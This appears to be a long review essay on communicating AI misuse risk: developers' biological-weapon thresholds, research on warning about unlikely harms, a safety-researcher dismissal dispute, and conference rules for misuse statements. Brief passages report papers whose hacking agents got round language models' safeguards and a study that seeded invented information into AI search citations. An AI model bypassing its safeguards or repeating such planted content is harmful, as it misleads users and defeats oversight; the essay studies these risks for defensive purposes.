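Soice and colleagues were right in 2023 that chatbots would help untrained people with the knowledge part, and the 2026 computer study is much better evidence for this than they had. They also wrote that dangerous viruses would become widely accessible "even to people with little or no laboratory training", but nothing in the laboratory trial supports this for the models of 2025. The trial's participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, which a terrorist would have to find. However, those models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues say that nobody should use their result as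 a worst case for newer ones.

### Precaution without proof

Developers can't run an eight-week trial before every release, so they have to judge how dangerous a new model is from quicker tests. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly assumed the higher level of danger.

The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds covers help for relative beginners with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. The higher one, as Anterola and colleagues quoted it in July 2026, concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" who want to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic provisionally declared the lower threshold crossed in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution, though its own trials had found that the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. It took the same view of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, and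 of Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's system card in September.

The higher threshold caused more trouble. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic admitted that if the wording was taken "at face value", that model and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new weapons. It said this "very literal reading" missed the risk it had in mind, and judged that the model had not reached the threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this in public. But outsiders have very little to check if a developer can decide that a model hasn't reached a threshold whose wording it meets. In November 2026, after rewording the threshold, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed it either.

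OpenAI usually says that it "treats" a model as having high capability. In 2025 it treated GPT-5, like ChatGPT agent, as having high biological capability without definitive evidence, and in April 2026 it treated GPT-5.5 as having high biological capability too. Google DeepMind, which has a single threshold for this kind of weapon, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

"We are treating this model as dangerous" describes a decision about safeguards, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding that the model is dangerous. Sceptics can just as easily take it as an admission that the company has found nothing. The phrase also becomes less informative each time a company uses it. If every leading model since early 2025 has had the same label, the label doesn't show whether the latest is more dangerous than the one before.

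Anthropic's policy explains why the label remains. As Anterola and colleagues quote it, a developer should be able to make "a compelling argument" that its model doesn't significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. The laboratory trial doesn't provide that argument, because it used models that are now out of date and couldn't rule out an increase of up to about 2.6 times. It doesn't show that the danger is real either. A developer could say: "In the largest trial so far, beginners with 2025 models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks. The trial could have missed a doubling, and nobody has repeated it with this model, so we are keeping the stronger safeguards."

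## Does warning about an unlikely harm cost the warner trust?

Anyone who warns about an unlikely harm will sometimes turn out to have been too careful, as will a developer that keeps strong safeguards on a model without proof of danger. If a harm has a 5% chance of happening, 19 times out of 20 it won't happen. Colleagues may then see the warner as an alarmist, as many people see OpenAI because of GPT-2. A researcher who expects this may decide to say nothing.

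There is good evidence that people fear losing trust if they warn about an unlikely harm. It is less clear whether they do lose it, because most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, health research and laboratory games. The evidence on AI itself comes from a survey of people in the field, an experiment with messages about chatbots, and a questionnaire at a public talk.

### The fear of looking foolish

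*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. If the virus came and there was no vaccine, millions would die. If it never came, the money would be wasted. Half learned that their names would be public and half that they would stay anonymous. The researchers assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously.

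On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average willingness to warn was 4.56 in public and 5.25 anonymously. They also worried more about blame when their names would be public (4.12 compared with 2.90). Even so, the named group leaned slightly towards warning.

The next study tested whether people fear blame more when the harm is unlikely. Participants imagined warning about a storm. For some it was very unlikely (1%) but would kill 100 million people, and for others it was almost certain (99%) and would kill 1 million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same. The 539 American participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously when the storm was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24), and they feared blame more (4.39 against 3.65). The 381 Chinese participants in the same study were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity for both storms.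 Elected local officials in the United States showed the same pattern as the American participants when the threat was to their town's revenue.

In another of the studies, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences imagined warning the public and the government about two AI risks over the next five years, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. Caviola and colleagues described the two as equally important to prepare for. The AI researchers' average concern about criticism was 3.56 for the unlikely risk and 2.96 for the likely one. The examples ranged from job losses to catastrophes, so the result is about AI risks in general, not misuse specifically.

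People were also more reluctant when nobody else had given the warning and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence behind it. The voice-cloning group would face both conditions if it were the first to warn banks about a kind of theft that nobody had yet attempted.

However, nobody in these studies had anything to lose. Giving up a quarter of an imaginary salary is easy, and an imaginary expert has no employer or rivals. In a real case, people might be more willing to speak up than they expect because the danger is real, or less willing because they have a real boss. The AI researchers reported how much they would worry about criticism, but we don't know how many warnings they have withheld. The promise that officials would listen also made anonymity look better than it usually is, since real officials may ignore an anonymous warning.

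### Judging a warning by what happened

The fear of blame has some basis. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. Suppose someone offers you $10 if a die lands on four and asks for $1 if it doesn't. You should accept, because you gain about 83 cents on average, but five times out of six you lose the dollar and may feel foolish. Caviola and colleagues found that judges and lawyers rated a decision to warn as less justifiable when the harm didn't occur than when it did. This is discouraging, because they often have to judge what somebody could reasonably have known at the time.

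Distrusting someone because the harms they warned about didn't happen can be unfair. Suppose a researcher warns about ten independent harms and correctly gives each a 5% chance of happening. The probability that none of them happens is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The researcher would have to warn about 14 such harms before at least one was more likely than not to happen.

Listeners should still trust the researcher a little less after ten misses. Another researcher might exaggerate, giving a 5% chance to harms that really have a 1% chance. If he made ten warnings, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the harms happened. The last column of this table shows the probability that a listener is dealing with the calibrated researcher, assuming the listener first thought the two equally likely.

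| Warnings, all of which failed | Chance of this if calibrated | Chance of this if exaggerating | Chance that the warner is calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% | 8% |

Sixty warnings about harms that never happened would be strong evidence against a researcher's judgment, but hardly any researcher gives that many in a career. One person's record on rare harms contains very little information, so past misses are a weak reason to dismiss the next warning. They are a much stronger reason if the researcher sounded sure. If a researcher gave each of ten harms a 50% chance and none happened, listeners would be right to stop paying attention, because accurate estimates would produce that result less than once in a thousand times.

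In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, by Kat Woods, a boy gives the correct odds, but the villagers hear "wolf" and stop coming, and the wolf eats them. A reader of the post distinguished a boy who says every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf from one who shouts that there *is* a wolf whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%. People will understandably ignore the second boy, as they ignore car alarms. An author who writes that criminals "will" use a method, but means that they might, is acting like the second boy.

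People may also ignore a warning they fully believe. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, the shepherd should accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. A commenter replied that the neighbours have less at stake. Suppose anyone who gets out of bed loses 1 unit, while a wolf attack loses the shepherd 100 units and each neighbour 10. If the chance of an attack is 5%, the shepherd expects to save 5 units by responding, but a neighbour expects to save only 0.5, which is less than the loss from getting up, so the neighbour stays in bed. The voice-cloning group could face the same problem if customers lose the stolen money while the bank pays for new checks. Better wording won't persuade the bank to act, but a rule that makes it refund the customers might.

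The same post suggests keeping score of people's predictions, so that listeners can judge a whole record instead of denouncing each miss. Warnings would then need to include a probability and a date. They would also need to be conditional, as another commenter's remark implies, so that a warning that prevents the harm doesn't count as a miss. For example, "a 5% chance within two years if banks change nothing" could be scored fairly.

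### Tornadoes and earthquakes

Weather services issue far more warnings than AI researchers do, so their false alarms are easier to study. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, yet many Americans still take shelter when warned. This suggests that a few false alarms don't reliably make people ignore later warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The statistical model controlled for factors such as tornado strength, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways.

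Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect from false tornado warnings in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. They matched each person to the official record for their county. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had passed without an observed tornado. The actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people said they had taken protective action. It also didn't match what people believed about their own area, and they generally thought warnings were more accurate than they are. False alarms can't do much damage to trust in a forecaster if the public doesn't notice them. An AI company may lose more trust, because its critics count its false alarms.

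Other results are also mixed. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) summarises one survey that found false alarms had no effect on people's plans to shelter and another that found a harmful effect. In a third, people who noticed more false alarms trusted the National Weather Service less and were then less inclined to act on its next warning. This is the closest the tornado research comes to measuring trust in whoever gives the warning, and it suggests that false alarms do reduce trust among people who notice them.

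Demuth and colleagues also interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, but many had nowhere safe to go, particularly those in manufactured homes. Officials often blame complacency when people don't shelter, and inaction can also look like distrust. The interviews offer another explanation, though they can't show how common it was. Similarly, a regional bank may believe a warning about voice cloning but do nothing because it has nobody who can rewrite its software.

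A late warning may damage trust more than a wrong one. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) reports how phone users said an alert had affected their trust after a 2025 earthquake in Turkey. Among those who had felt no shaking, 398 said they trusted the alerts less and 1,022 said it made no difference. The loss of trust was concentrated among people whose alert arrived after the shaking. This gives some support to warning early, although an earthquake alert comes only seconds ahead and a misuse warning may come years ahead.

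General advice from the field is also mixed. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't stop people from responding as long as they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act beforehand, but it also says that openness can increase trust in the message and its source.

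### Saying how likely the harm is

Experiments mostly suggest that giving the odds keeps readers listening, although authors sometimes leave them out because they worry that "probably not" will do the opposite. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 students decided each day whether to salt a town's roads, when salting cost $1,000 in play money and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000 (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015).

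At those prices, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, so even perfect advice produces many false alarms. In the normal version, 64% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms. When the researchers raised this to 68%, students trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less often, though the effect was moderate. Telling students the chance of freezing improved their compliance and their decisions, and it helped more than reducing false alarms did.

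Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, looked more closely at how trust declines. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. For some students, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. Some students saw the chance of a loss in each round, some saw only a recommendation, and some saw both.

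Without guidance, most students in this version took the risk. When protection was the better choice, students who saw only a recommendation bought it 62% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw the probability and 82% for those who saw both. False alarms made students less likely to follow later advice in every version, especially when they had seen only a recommendation. In a follow-up experiment, explaining how the recommendation was worked out did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

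The result reversed when protection cost only 25 tokens. Most students were already inclined to buy it, and when buying was the better choice, they did so 87% of the time after a plain recommendation but only 78% of the time when they saw the probability. So giving the odds can weaken a warning to people who are already careful. This is less of a concern for an author who wants banks or software companies to act, because they are usually inclined to do nothing.

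Both experiments differ somewhat from a misuse warning. In the expensive version of the game, the harm that justified protection was likely, though the road-salting threshold of 20% is closer to the disputed cases. Students also learned immediately whether the harm had happened, and the probabilities they saw were correct, which nobody can guarantee for a guess about what fraudsters will do next year.

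The most direct evidence on trust in the warner comes from Caviola and colleagues. In one of their studies, participants judged someone who had warned about a risk that didn't occur, and found the person more trustworthy and less to blame if the warning had stated how likely the risk was. An author loses very little by adding "we think this is unlikely, but banks should prepare for it", and gains some protection if the thefts never happen.

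Some authors don't know the probability of the harm, and may have to write that it is somewhere between 0.5% and 5% and that nobody has measured it. These experiments didn't test whether admitting uncertainty about the probability itself, rather than giving a known probability, lowers trust. Using words like "possible" instead is also risky, since people interpret such terms very differently, as Bolton and Katok note.

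Volcanologists have a similar problem when they warn of an eruption that doesn't happen. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests treating alerts like fire-danger ratings, as signs of raised risk instead of predictions that an eruption will come. A village can have a week of high fire danger and no fire without losing trust in the fire service.

### When frightening people works

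A fear appeal is a message that uses fear to change behaviour. Much of the research on fear appeals concerns health, but cybersecurity campaigns also rely on them to persuade people to take precautions against attackers they will never see. A review of 127 papers, cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), found that fear appeals generally work. They work better when they also tell people how to respond.

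According to the Extended Parallel Process Model, a common theory of fear appeals, people who receive a frightening message consider how serious the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. People who feel threatened tend to act if they also feel capable, but if they feel helpless, they may deal with the fear by avoiding the subject, and this is when a fear appeal is most likely to backfire. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* summarises an earlier review, which found that moderate fear persuades best and that showing people an effective response matters more than frightening them.

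This gives a fairly practical test for a warning about computer crime, which is whether it gives people something to do. "Criminals can copy your grandson's voice from a voicemail" only frightens a grandmother. If the warning adds that she should hang up and call him back on his usual number, she can protect herself, however good the clones become. The alarmist sentence about the invented paper fails this test even if its facts are right. A public warning about a bank's voice checks is worse, because customers can't fix the bank's software. Telling the bank would be better, or at least telling customers how to switch the checks off.

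Even a good warning loses its effect over time. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes how warnings about rare dangers compete with people's own experience. Someone who hears about voice cloning in March and then has 200 ordinary phone calls will probably be less careful by December. They still trust whoever gave the warning, since none of those calls was a false alarm, but the danger has come to seem remote. A precaution that people take once, like agreeing on a password, should therefore last better than advice to stay alert.

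### Trust in the AI and trust in the messenger

Zhou and colleagues ran one of the few controlled experiments on messages about AI risks. They showed 500 American adults scripted conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. Of these adults, 116 saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a set of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer.

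People who had read the cards trusted chatbots less as a source of health information than people who hadn't, averaging 2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks had a larger effect than general ones. But readers of the cards were no more confident about when to use a chatbot (3.85 against 3.97, a difference that could easily be chance). Many wrote that they should check important information, but few said how. They had learned about a danger without learning what to do about it, a gap that research on fear appeals also describes.

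The AI warnings in this experiment cost the chatbot some of the participants' trust, which may be a good thing if they had trusted it too much. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask whether people trusted whoever had written the cards, but a few comments bear on that question. One participant wrote that the AI in the examples gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used", and another put the difference down to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. Readers who think somebody has picked unfair examples may well start to doubt that person, so the voice-cloning group has good reason to say how often its clones failed as well as playing the best one.

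The result also may not apply to misuse. The cards described a chatbot's failures, so they made it look less competent. A warning about voice cloning implies that the technology works very well, so it could make people trust the product's abilities more and its makers less. An experiment on misuse warnings would need to measure trust in the tool, the company and the person giving the warning separately.

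Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about human extinction from AI and matched 89 people's answers from before and after. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from around 50% to around 70%. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

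The audience had chosen to come, and Soares was the speaker and an author of the study. The questionnaire had no question about what anybody thought of him. Ten experts are too few to show much, but the difference is what one would expect if they had heard the arguments before. A forceful warning may win over newcomers without improving the speaker's standing among colleagues, whose opinion many researchers worry about.

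### What a warning can cost an insider

People who give warnings at work risk their relationships with colleagues as well as their reputation with strangers. In *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, an interview study of cancer-ward staff, a third of participants feared the consequences of speaking up about safety, including angry reactions, damaged relationships and a reputation for being "difficult". Some had stopped raising concerns because doing so had never changed anything. They were mostly worried about pointing out everyday lapses in front of colleagues, and such lapses are far easier to demonstrate than a speculative misuse risk.

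Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that when an organisation faces new kinds of risk, other departments may resent the attention and money its safety team gets, and so may attack the team members' motives. Price thinks managers should treat it as a danger sign if they look down on a messenger because they dislike the message. An unwelcome message can still be wrong, so managers also have to look at the evidence.

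On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

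The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was Korbak's way of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, but said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company may have good reasons for confidentiality, and an employee may break its rules while raising a real concern. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what information changed hands, whether METR was entitled to it, and how OpenAI treats people who break the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's explanation becomes more believable if it fires those people too, and the researchers' becomes more believable if it usually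 just reprimands them.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. Staff who can't tell exactly what the three did wrong don't know what they may safely say to an evaluator, so the careful ones will say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect without reopening the case by publishing what its employees are free to tell outside evaluators.

A researcher who warns about an unlikely harm risks losing their employer's trust, but the public may react differently. Someone who risks their job by speaking up has a strong reason not to warn when there is nothing to fear, so outsiders may take their warning more seriously than one from a company that wants publicity. Taking that risk shows only that the researcher is sincere, though, and they can still be mistaken about the danger.

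Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts warn anonymously. An institution would publish each expert's estimate, reasons, evidence and expertise, and perhaps the type of organisation they work for, but not their name. This would remove much of the fear that Caviola and colleagues found in their studies. It might not protect anyone in a small field, because only a handful of people could have written a detailed account of one lab's unreleased model. Leaving out the details would protect the expert but give readers little reason to believe the warning.

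Their studies also found that people are more willing to warn once others have done so. In a simulation, those who thought a risk was likely, or who cared less about their reputation, spoke first and made it easier for the rest. Such a cascade could end a harmful silence, but the public may hear first from whoever has the highest estimate of the risk, and people who join later may endorse the warning without adding any evidence.

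They also make a less dramatic suggestion that is probably easier to adopt, which is that an institution could regularly ask all its experts to list the risks they see, including unlikely and speculative ones, and to say how likely each one is. A researcher who answers a routine question is less exposed than one who raises the subject alone, and can put a risk at 1% if that is their estimate.

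## What authors are asked to say about misuse, what they say, and a worked example

Some conferences ask every author about possible harms, so no author is alone in raising the subject. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began doing this in 2020, and some computer security conferences now reject papers whose authors don't answer. Several teams have since counted what authors wrote, and the clearest result is that authors mention misuse much more often than they report doing anything about it.

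### What the rules require

In 2020, NeurIPS told all its authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, "both positive and negative". *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers wanted the field to think about "potential nefarious uses" of its research as well as the benefits. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and anyone submitting a very theoretical paper could write that it didn't apply.

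This lasted one year. The organisers of the 2021 conference said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility, and they replaced the statement with a checklist. One of its questions was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. They got one extra page for this and other new requirements, but an author short of space could use it for another experiment.

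In its 2021 recommendations on publishing, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to divide the work among authors, research managers and conference organisers. It suggested, for example, that managers consider a project's consequences early and give credit to researchers who point out harmful ones.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) contains an eight-question checklist specifically about misuse, for researchers who work on language. The first question is whether the authors stated what their work is for. The next four are whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three are whether the authors used any available help to limit misuse, whether they had relevant ethics training, and whether an ethics board reviewed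 and approved the work.

The voice-cloning group would have some trouble with this list. Kaffee and colleagues considered a question about crime but left it out because they thought it was too broad and that the other questions would cover it. So bank fraud would have to go under harm to some group in society. The four questions about uses also cover only what somebody *can* do, so a "yes" shows only that the work is dual use. No question covers how likely the misuse is or what people could already do before the work. Kaffee and colleagues do say that a checklist is only a starting point for discussion.

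Security conferences ask the most of authors on ethics and misuse. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated) compares the 2026 rules of six of them. All six reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. Two, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, require a separate ethics section in every submission. Only two list misuse as a separate item, and both ask for it only under certain conditions.

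USENIX has the most detailed rules. It requires an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations", in which authors must work out whom their research could affect and how, or justify another approach. They must also attest that their plans for after publication are ethical. The organisers can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly titled. A second appendix covers code and data, which authors must now either share when they submit the paper or explain why they can't. One acceptable reason is that attackers could use the material before defences are in place.

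*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports that when USENIX Security first required the ethics section, for its 2025 conference, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round of submissions, mainly because they lacked it.

### What authors wrote when they had to write something

Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of authors effectively opted out. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It discussed misuse in detail, and the paper's authors included people whose main job had been to analyse such problems.

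Authors were more willing to discuss good effects than bad ones. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. Their word counts also suggest that deliberate misuse received little attention. "Malicious" appeared 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements contained it, while "privacy" appeared 403 times. Some authors will have described misuse in other words, but "surveillance", for example, appeared only 79 times.

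A separate survey of NeurIPS authors helps explain the short statements. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on theirs, and just under half less than one hour. They also disagreed about what the organisers wanted. Some described only effects on their own technical field, and some considered only what might happen in the next six months. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the official guidance was limited.

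These statements are from 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, so they are a poor guide to what authors would write today. Kaffee and colleagues found a similar pattern two years later, though. Of the 48 language researchers and practitioners who completed their survey, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their work, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The most common answer to a question about preventing misuse, from 31.8%, was that they did nothing. The next most common was to choose topics that seemed hard to misuse. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the field as a whole may do even less. (One participant who evidently didn't care for it left the comment "Please don't ruin science.")

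Security researchers routinely deal with attacks, but until recently most wrote nothing about ethics either. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) read all 1,154 papers from four leading conferences in 2024, when discussing ethics was still optional, and found no such discussion in 839. Many of those 839 were theoretical or proposed better defences. Only 159 papers discussed reducing risks or balancing them against benefits. Authors who wrote about ethics mostly described how they had protected the people they studied and told companies about flaws.

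### Naming the danger and doing something about it

Happe and Cito found 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Misuse is hard to overlook in these papers because anyone who gets hold of such an agent can use it against someone who hasn't agreed to a test. They recorded what each paper reported about ethics.

| What the paper reported | Papers out of 54 |
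|---|---|
| Steps to stop the agent damaging the researchers' own lab or test target | 49 (91%) |
| Recognition that the work is dual use | 31 (57%) |
| Publication of the source code | 21 (39%) |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 (15%) |
| Recognition that better AI models would raise the potential for abuse | 2 (4%) |

To count as taking a concrete measure, authors had to report a flaw to whoever could fix it, restrict access to their tool for security reasons, or give defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Ordinary advice, such as making a system harder to break into, didn't count. If it had, about a third of the papers would have qualified. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 15 offered no advice or protection of any kind.

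Nearly all the authors took care to run their agents safely, either in sealed-off systems or with a person approving each command. These precautions protect the experiment, but a criminal who downloads the code can remove them. Nine papers described getting round a language model's built-in safeguards, but none reported telling the model's developer how.

Papers that published code or attack prompts mentioned dual use more often (19 of 27) than papers that published neither (12 of 27). Perhaps releasing a tool prompts people to think about who will use it. Whatever the reason, a paragraph about misuse is very weak evidence of whether the authors held anything back.

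The nearly four-to-one ratio of recognition to action depends on a strict definition of action. Happe and Cito could count only what the papers report, so they would miss a team that privately warned a company or withheld its code for safety without saying so. Twenty-three papers don't mention whether their code is available. On the most generous reading, 52 papers showed some awareness of the danger and 38 teams did something about it. Most of the agents also automate attacks that defenders already know, so ordinary advice may often be appropriate. Even so, authors who have taken a precaution usually have good reason to mention it, and very few did.

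The 4% may matter most for how long a statement stays true. A hacking agent is largely a program that sends questions to a language model and acts on the answers, so its owner can often improve it without more research by switching to a newer model. A statement that an agent fails at most attacks may therefore stop being true once the model is replaced. Nine papers mentioned that future models would affect their agent, but seven of them discussed only the benefits. Happe and Cito want authors to discuss how better models could change their analysis.

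They doubt that the 2026 rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might be harmed. They want conferences to ask "what concrete steps prevent it, and what residual harm is accepted?" USENIX already comes close, since it requires authors to list either their mitigations or the risks that remain.

### A code for claims and for secrets

Navaie, cited earlier for the principle that severe risks need stronger evidence, published a much fuller set of proposed rules in July 2026. The code is for AI safety research, where the typical claim is that a system or method is safe, but several of its eight principles would work just as well for a claim that something is dangerous.

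The most useful requirement for misuse statements is that authors match the strength of every claim to measured support, such as the size of an effect and the range of uncertainty around it. Authors should also label conjecture clearly, so that readers don't mistake it for a finding. What else they must do depends on how people will use the claim. Exploratory work needs little more than labelled conjectures, a list of known uncertainties and a note of any conflicts of interest. A claim that will be used to justify releasing a system must meet nearly all the requirements, including an attempt by outsiders to prove it wrong.

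Navaie puts the rule on labelling conjecture under the eighth principle, but the scoring guide for that principle checks whether authors explain how their claims should affect decisions. A paper could therefore get full marks without labelling anything as conjecture.

For research that might help criminals, Navaie sets out a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. The last column applies it to the voice cloner.

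| Level | What the authors release | What the voice-cloning group might do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, permitted data, tests and overall results | Publish everything |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the parts that would help an attacker | Publish the method and results without the model weights |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to approved outsiders | Let a fraud researcher repeat the bank test |
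| L3, delayed release | The reason for withholding now, and the material later | Release the weights once banks have changed their checks |

The levels aren't strictly ordered, and a group could easily combine the last three. The main use of the levels is to separate the evidence for a claim from the means of causing harm. Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish trial results without publishing how to make the drug.

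A group that withholds something has to complete a record with five parts:

1. A threat model, including the scale of the possible misuse.
2. How plausible the harm is and how large it could be.
3. Whether some lesser step, such as removing details, would be enough.
4. The level of the ladder that applies.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering.

If any part is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. A committee decides, and it includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. They state in a signed public entry what kind of material they have withheld and when they will review it again. Anyone can challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members must be new.

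This is a reasonable way to decide who checks details that stay secret. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they know who has seen it, and they can complain if the date passes and nothing happens. The weak point is that the lead researcher sits on the first committee and may have other reasons for keeping the material private.

Hardly anyone has tested the code. Navaie alone scored the ten papers in the pilot, which measured what authors already do and so can't show whether the code would improve anything. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%. In a separate trial of the scoring guide on eight papers, a second person scored three of them and agreed with the first on 83% of the scores. This suggests that two people can use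 the guide similarly, but not that papers with higher scores are more reliable. Navaie acknowledges this, and a larger study with two scorers is under way.

### Boilerplate and burden

The most common objection to such rules is that people will learn to satisfy them without thinking. Several of the 20 security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too much regulation would lead authors to merely comply, for example by asking a language model to write the ethics section. Sri Ramulu and colleagues worried that even describing current practice might encourage "compliance"-thinking. A language model can write a fluent page on who might suffer from voice cloning, and a reviewer would have trouble telling it from a page that someone had spent an hour thinking about.

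Authors also have little incentive to be candid. If they describe a serious danger, reviewers may ask for more work or reject the paper, whereas a mild paragraph about possible bias will probably draw no comment. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that this pressure may lead researchers to discuss minor risks, or ones that don't threaten their own interests.

Navaie proposes making empty compliance risky, partly by having conferences check a random sample of accepted papers. If a conference checks 5% of them, an author who makes a false statement about released material in one paper has a 5% chance of facing a check, while a large lab that does so in 20 papers has about a 64% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.95^20). The threat therefore works better against large labs than against someone who publishes once. It also works only for things an inspector can verify, such as whether the group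 told the bank, and not for whether anyone thought hard about fraudsters.

This is a good reason to ask authors what they did, since they can't answer with general remarks. A required section may help honest authors too. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers (2025)* suggests that many papers neglect ethics because their authors don't realise what the work could lead to. At NeurIPS, 75% of those who wrote theoretical papers attempted a statement even though the organisers had told them they didn't have to.

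The second objection is that small groups will find the rules much harder to follow. A company with a safety team can convene a committee in a week. Three students may not know any outside expert, and their university's ethics board probably considers only risks to people who take part in experiments. In Kaffee and colleagues' survey, 14% of respondents had no institutional help with dual use. Hantke's interviewees also complained that the rules change every year and differ between conferences, which is hardest on people who submit only occasionally.

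Navaie accepts that the code could entrench large, well-equipped labs, and suggests funding independent checks from research budgets and sharing the tools for testing. Until that funding exists, it makes sense to ask small groups for less. A paragraph that states the evidence, the baseline and what the group has withheld takes an afternoon to write. A committee should be required only when the possible harm is large or the release can't be undone.

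### A real statement

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), due to appear at a security conference in March 2027, has a fairly good misuse statement. The researchers tested whether ordinary posts on public websites could get invented information into AI search services' answers. Eight of the ten services cited a made-up concept within seven days. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to post about an invented research topic, and one service cited a post within an hour of its publication.

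In a section on dual use, they admit that manipulators could copy their method. They publish it anyway because firms already sell the service, because they think their measurements will help defenders more than manipulators, and because nobody could judge the problem without the measurements. They are withholding the templates they used to write the posts, may release summary data after a review, and have reported their findings to all ten services.

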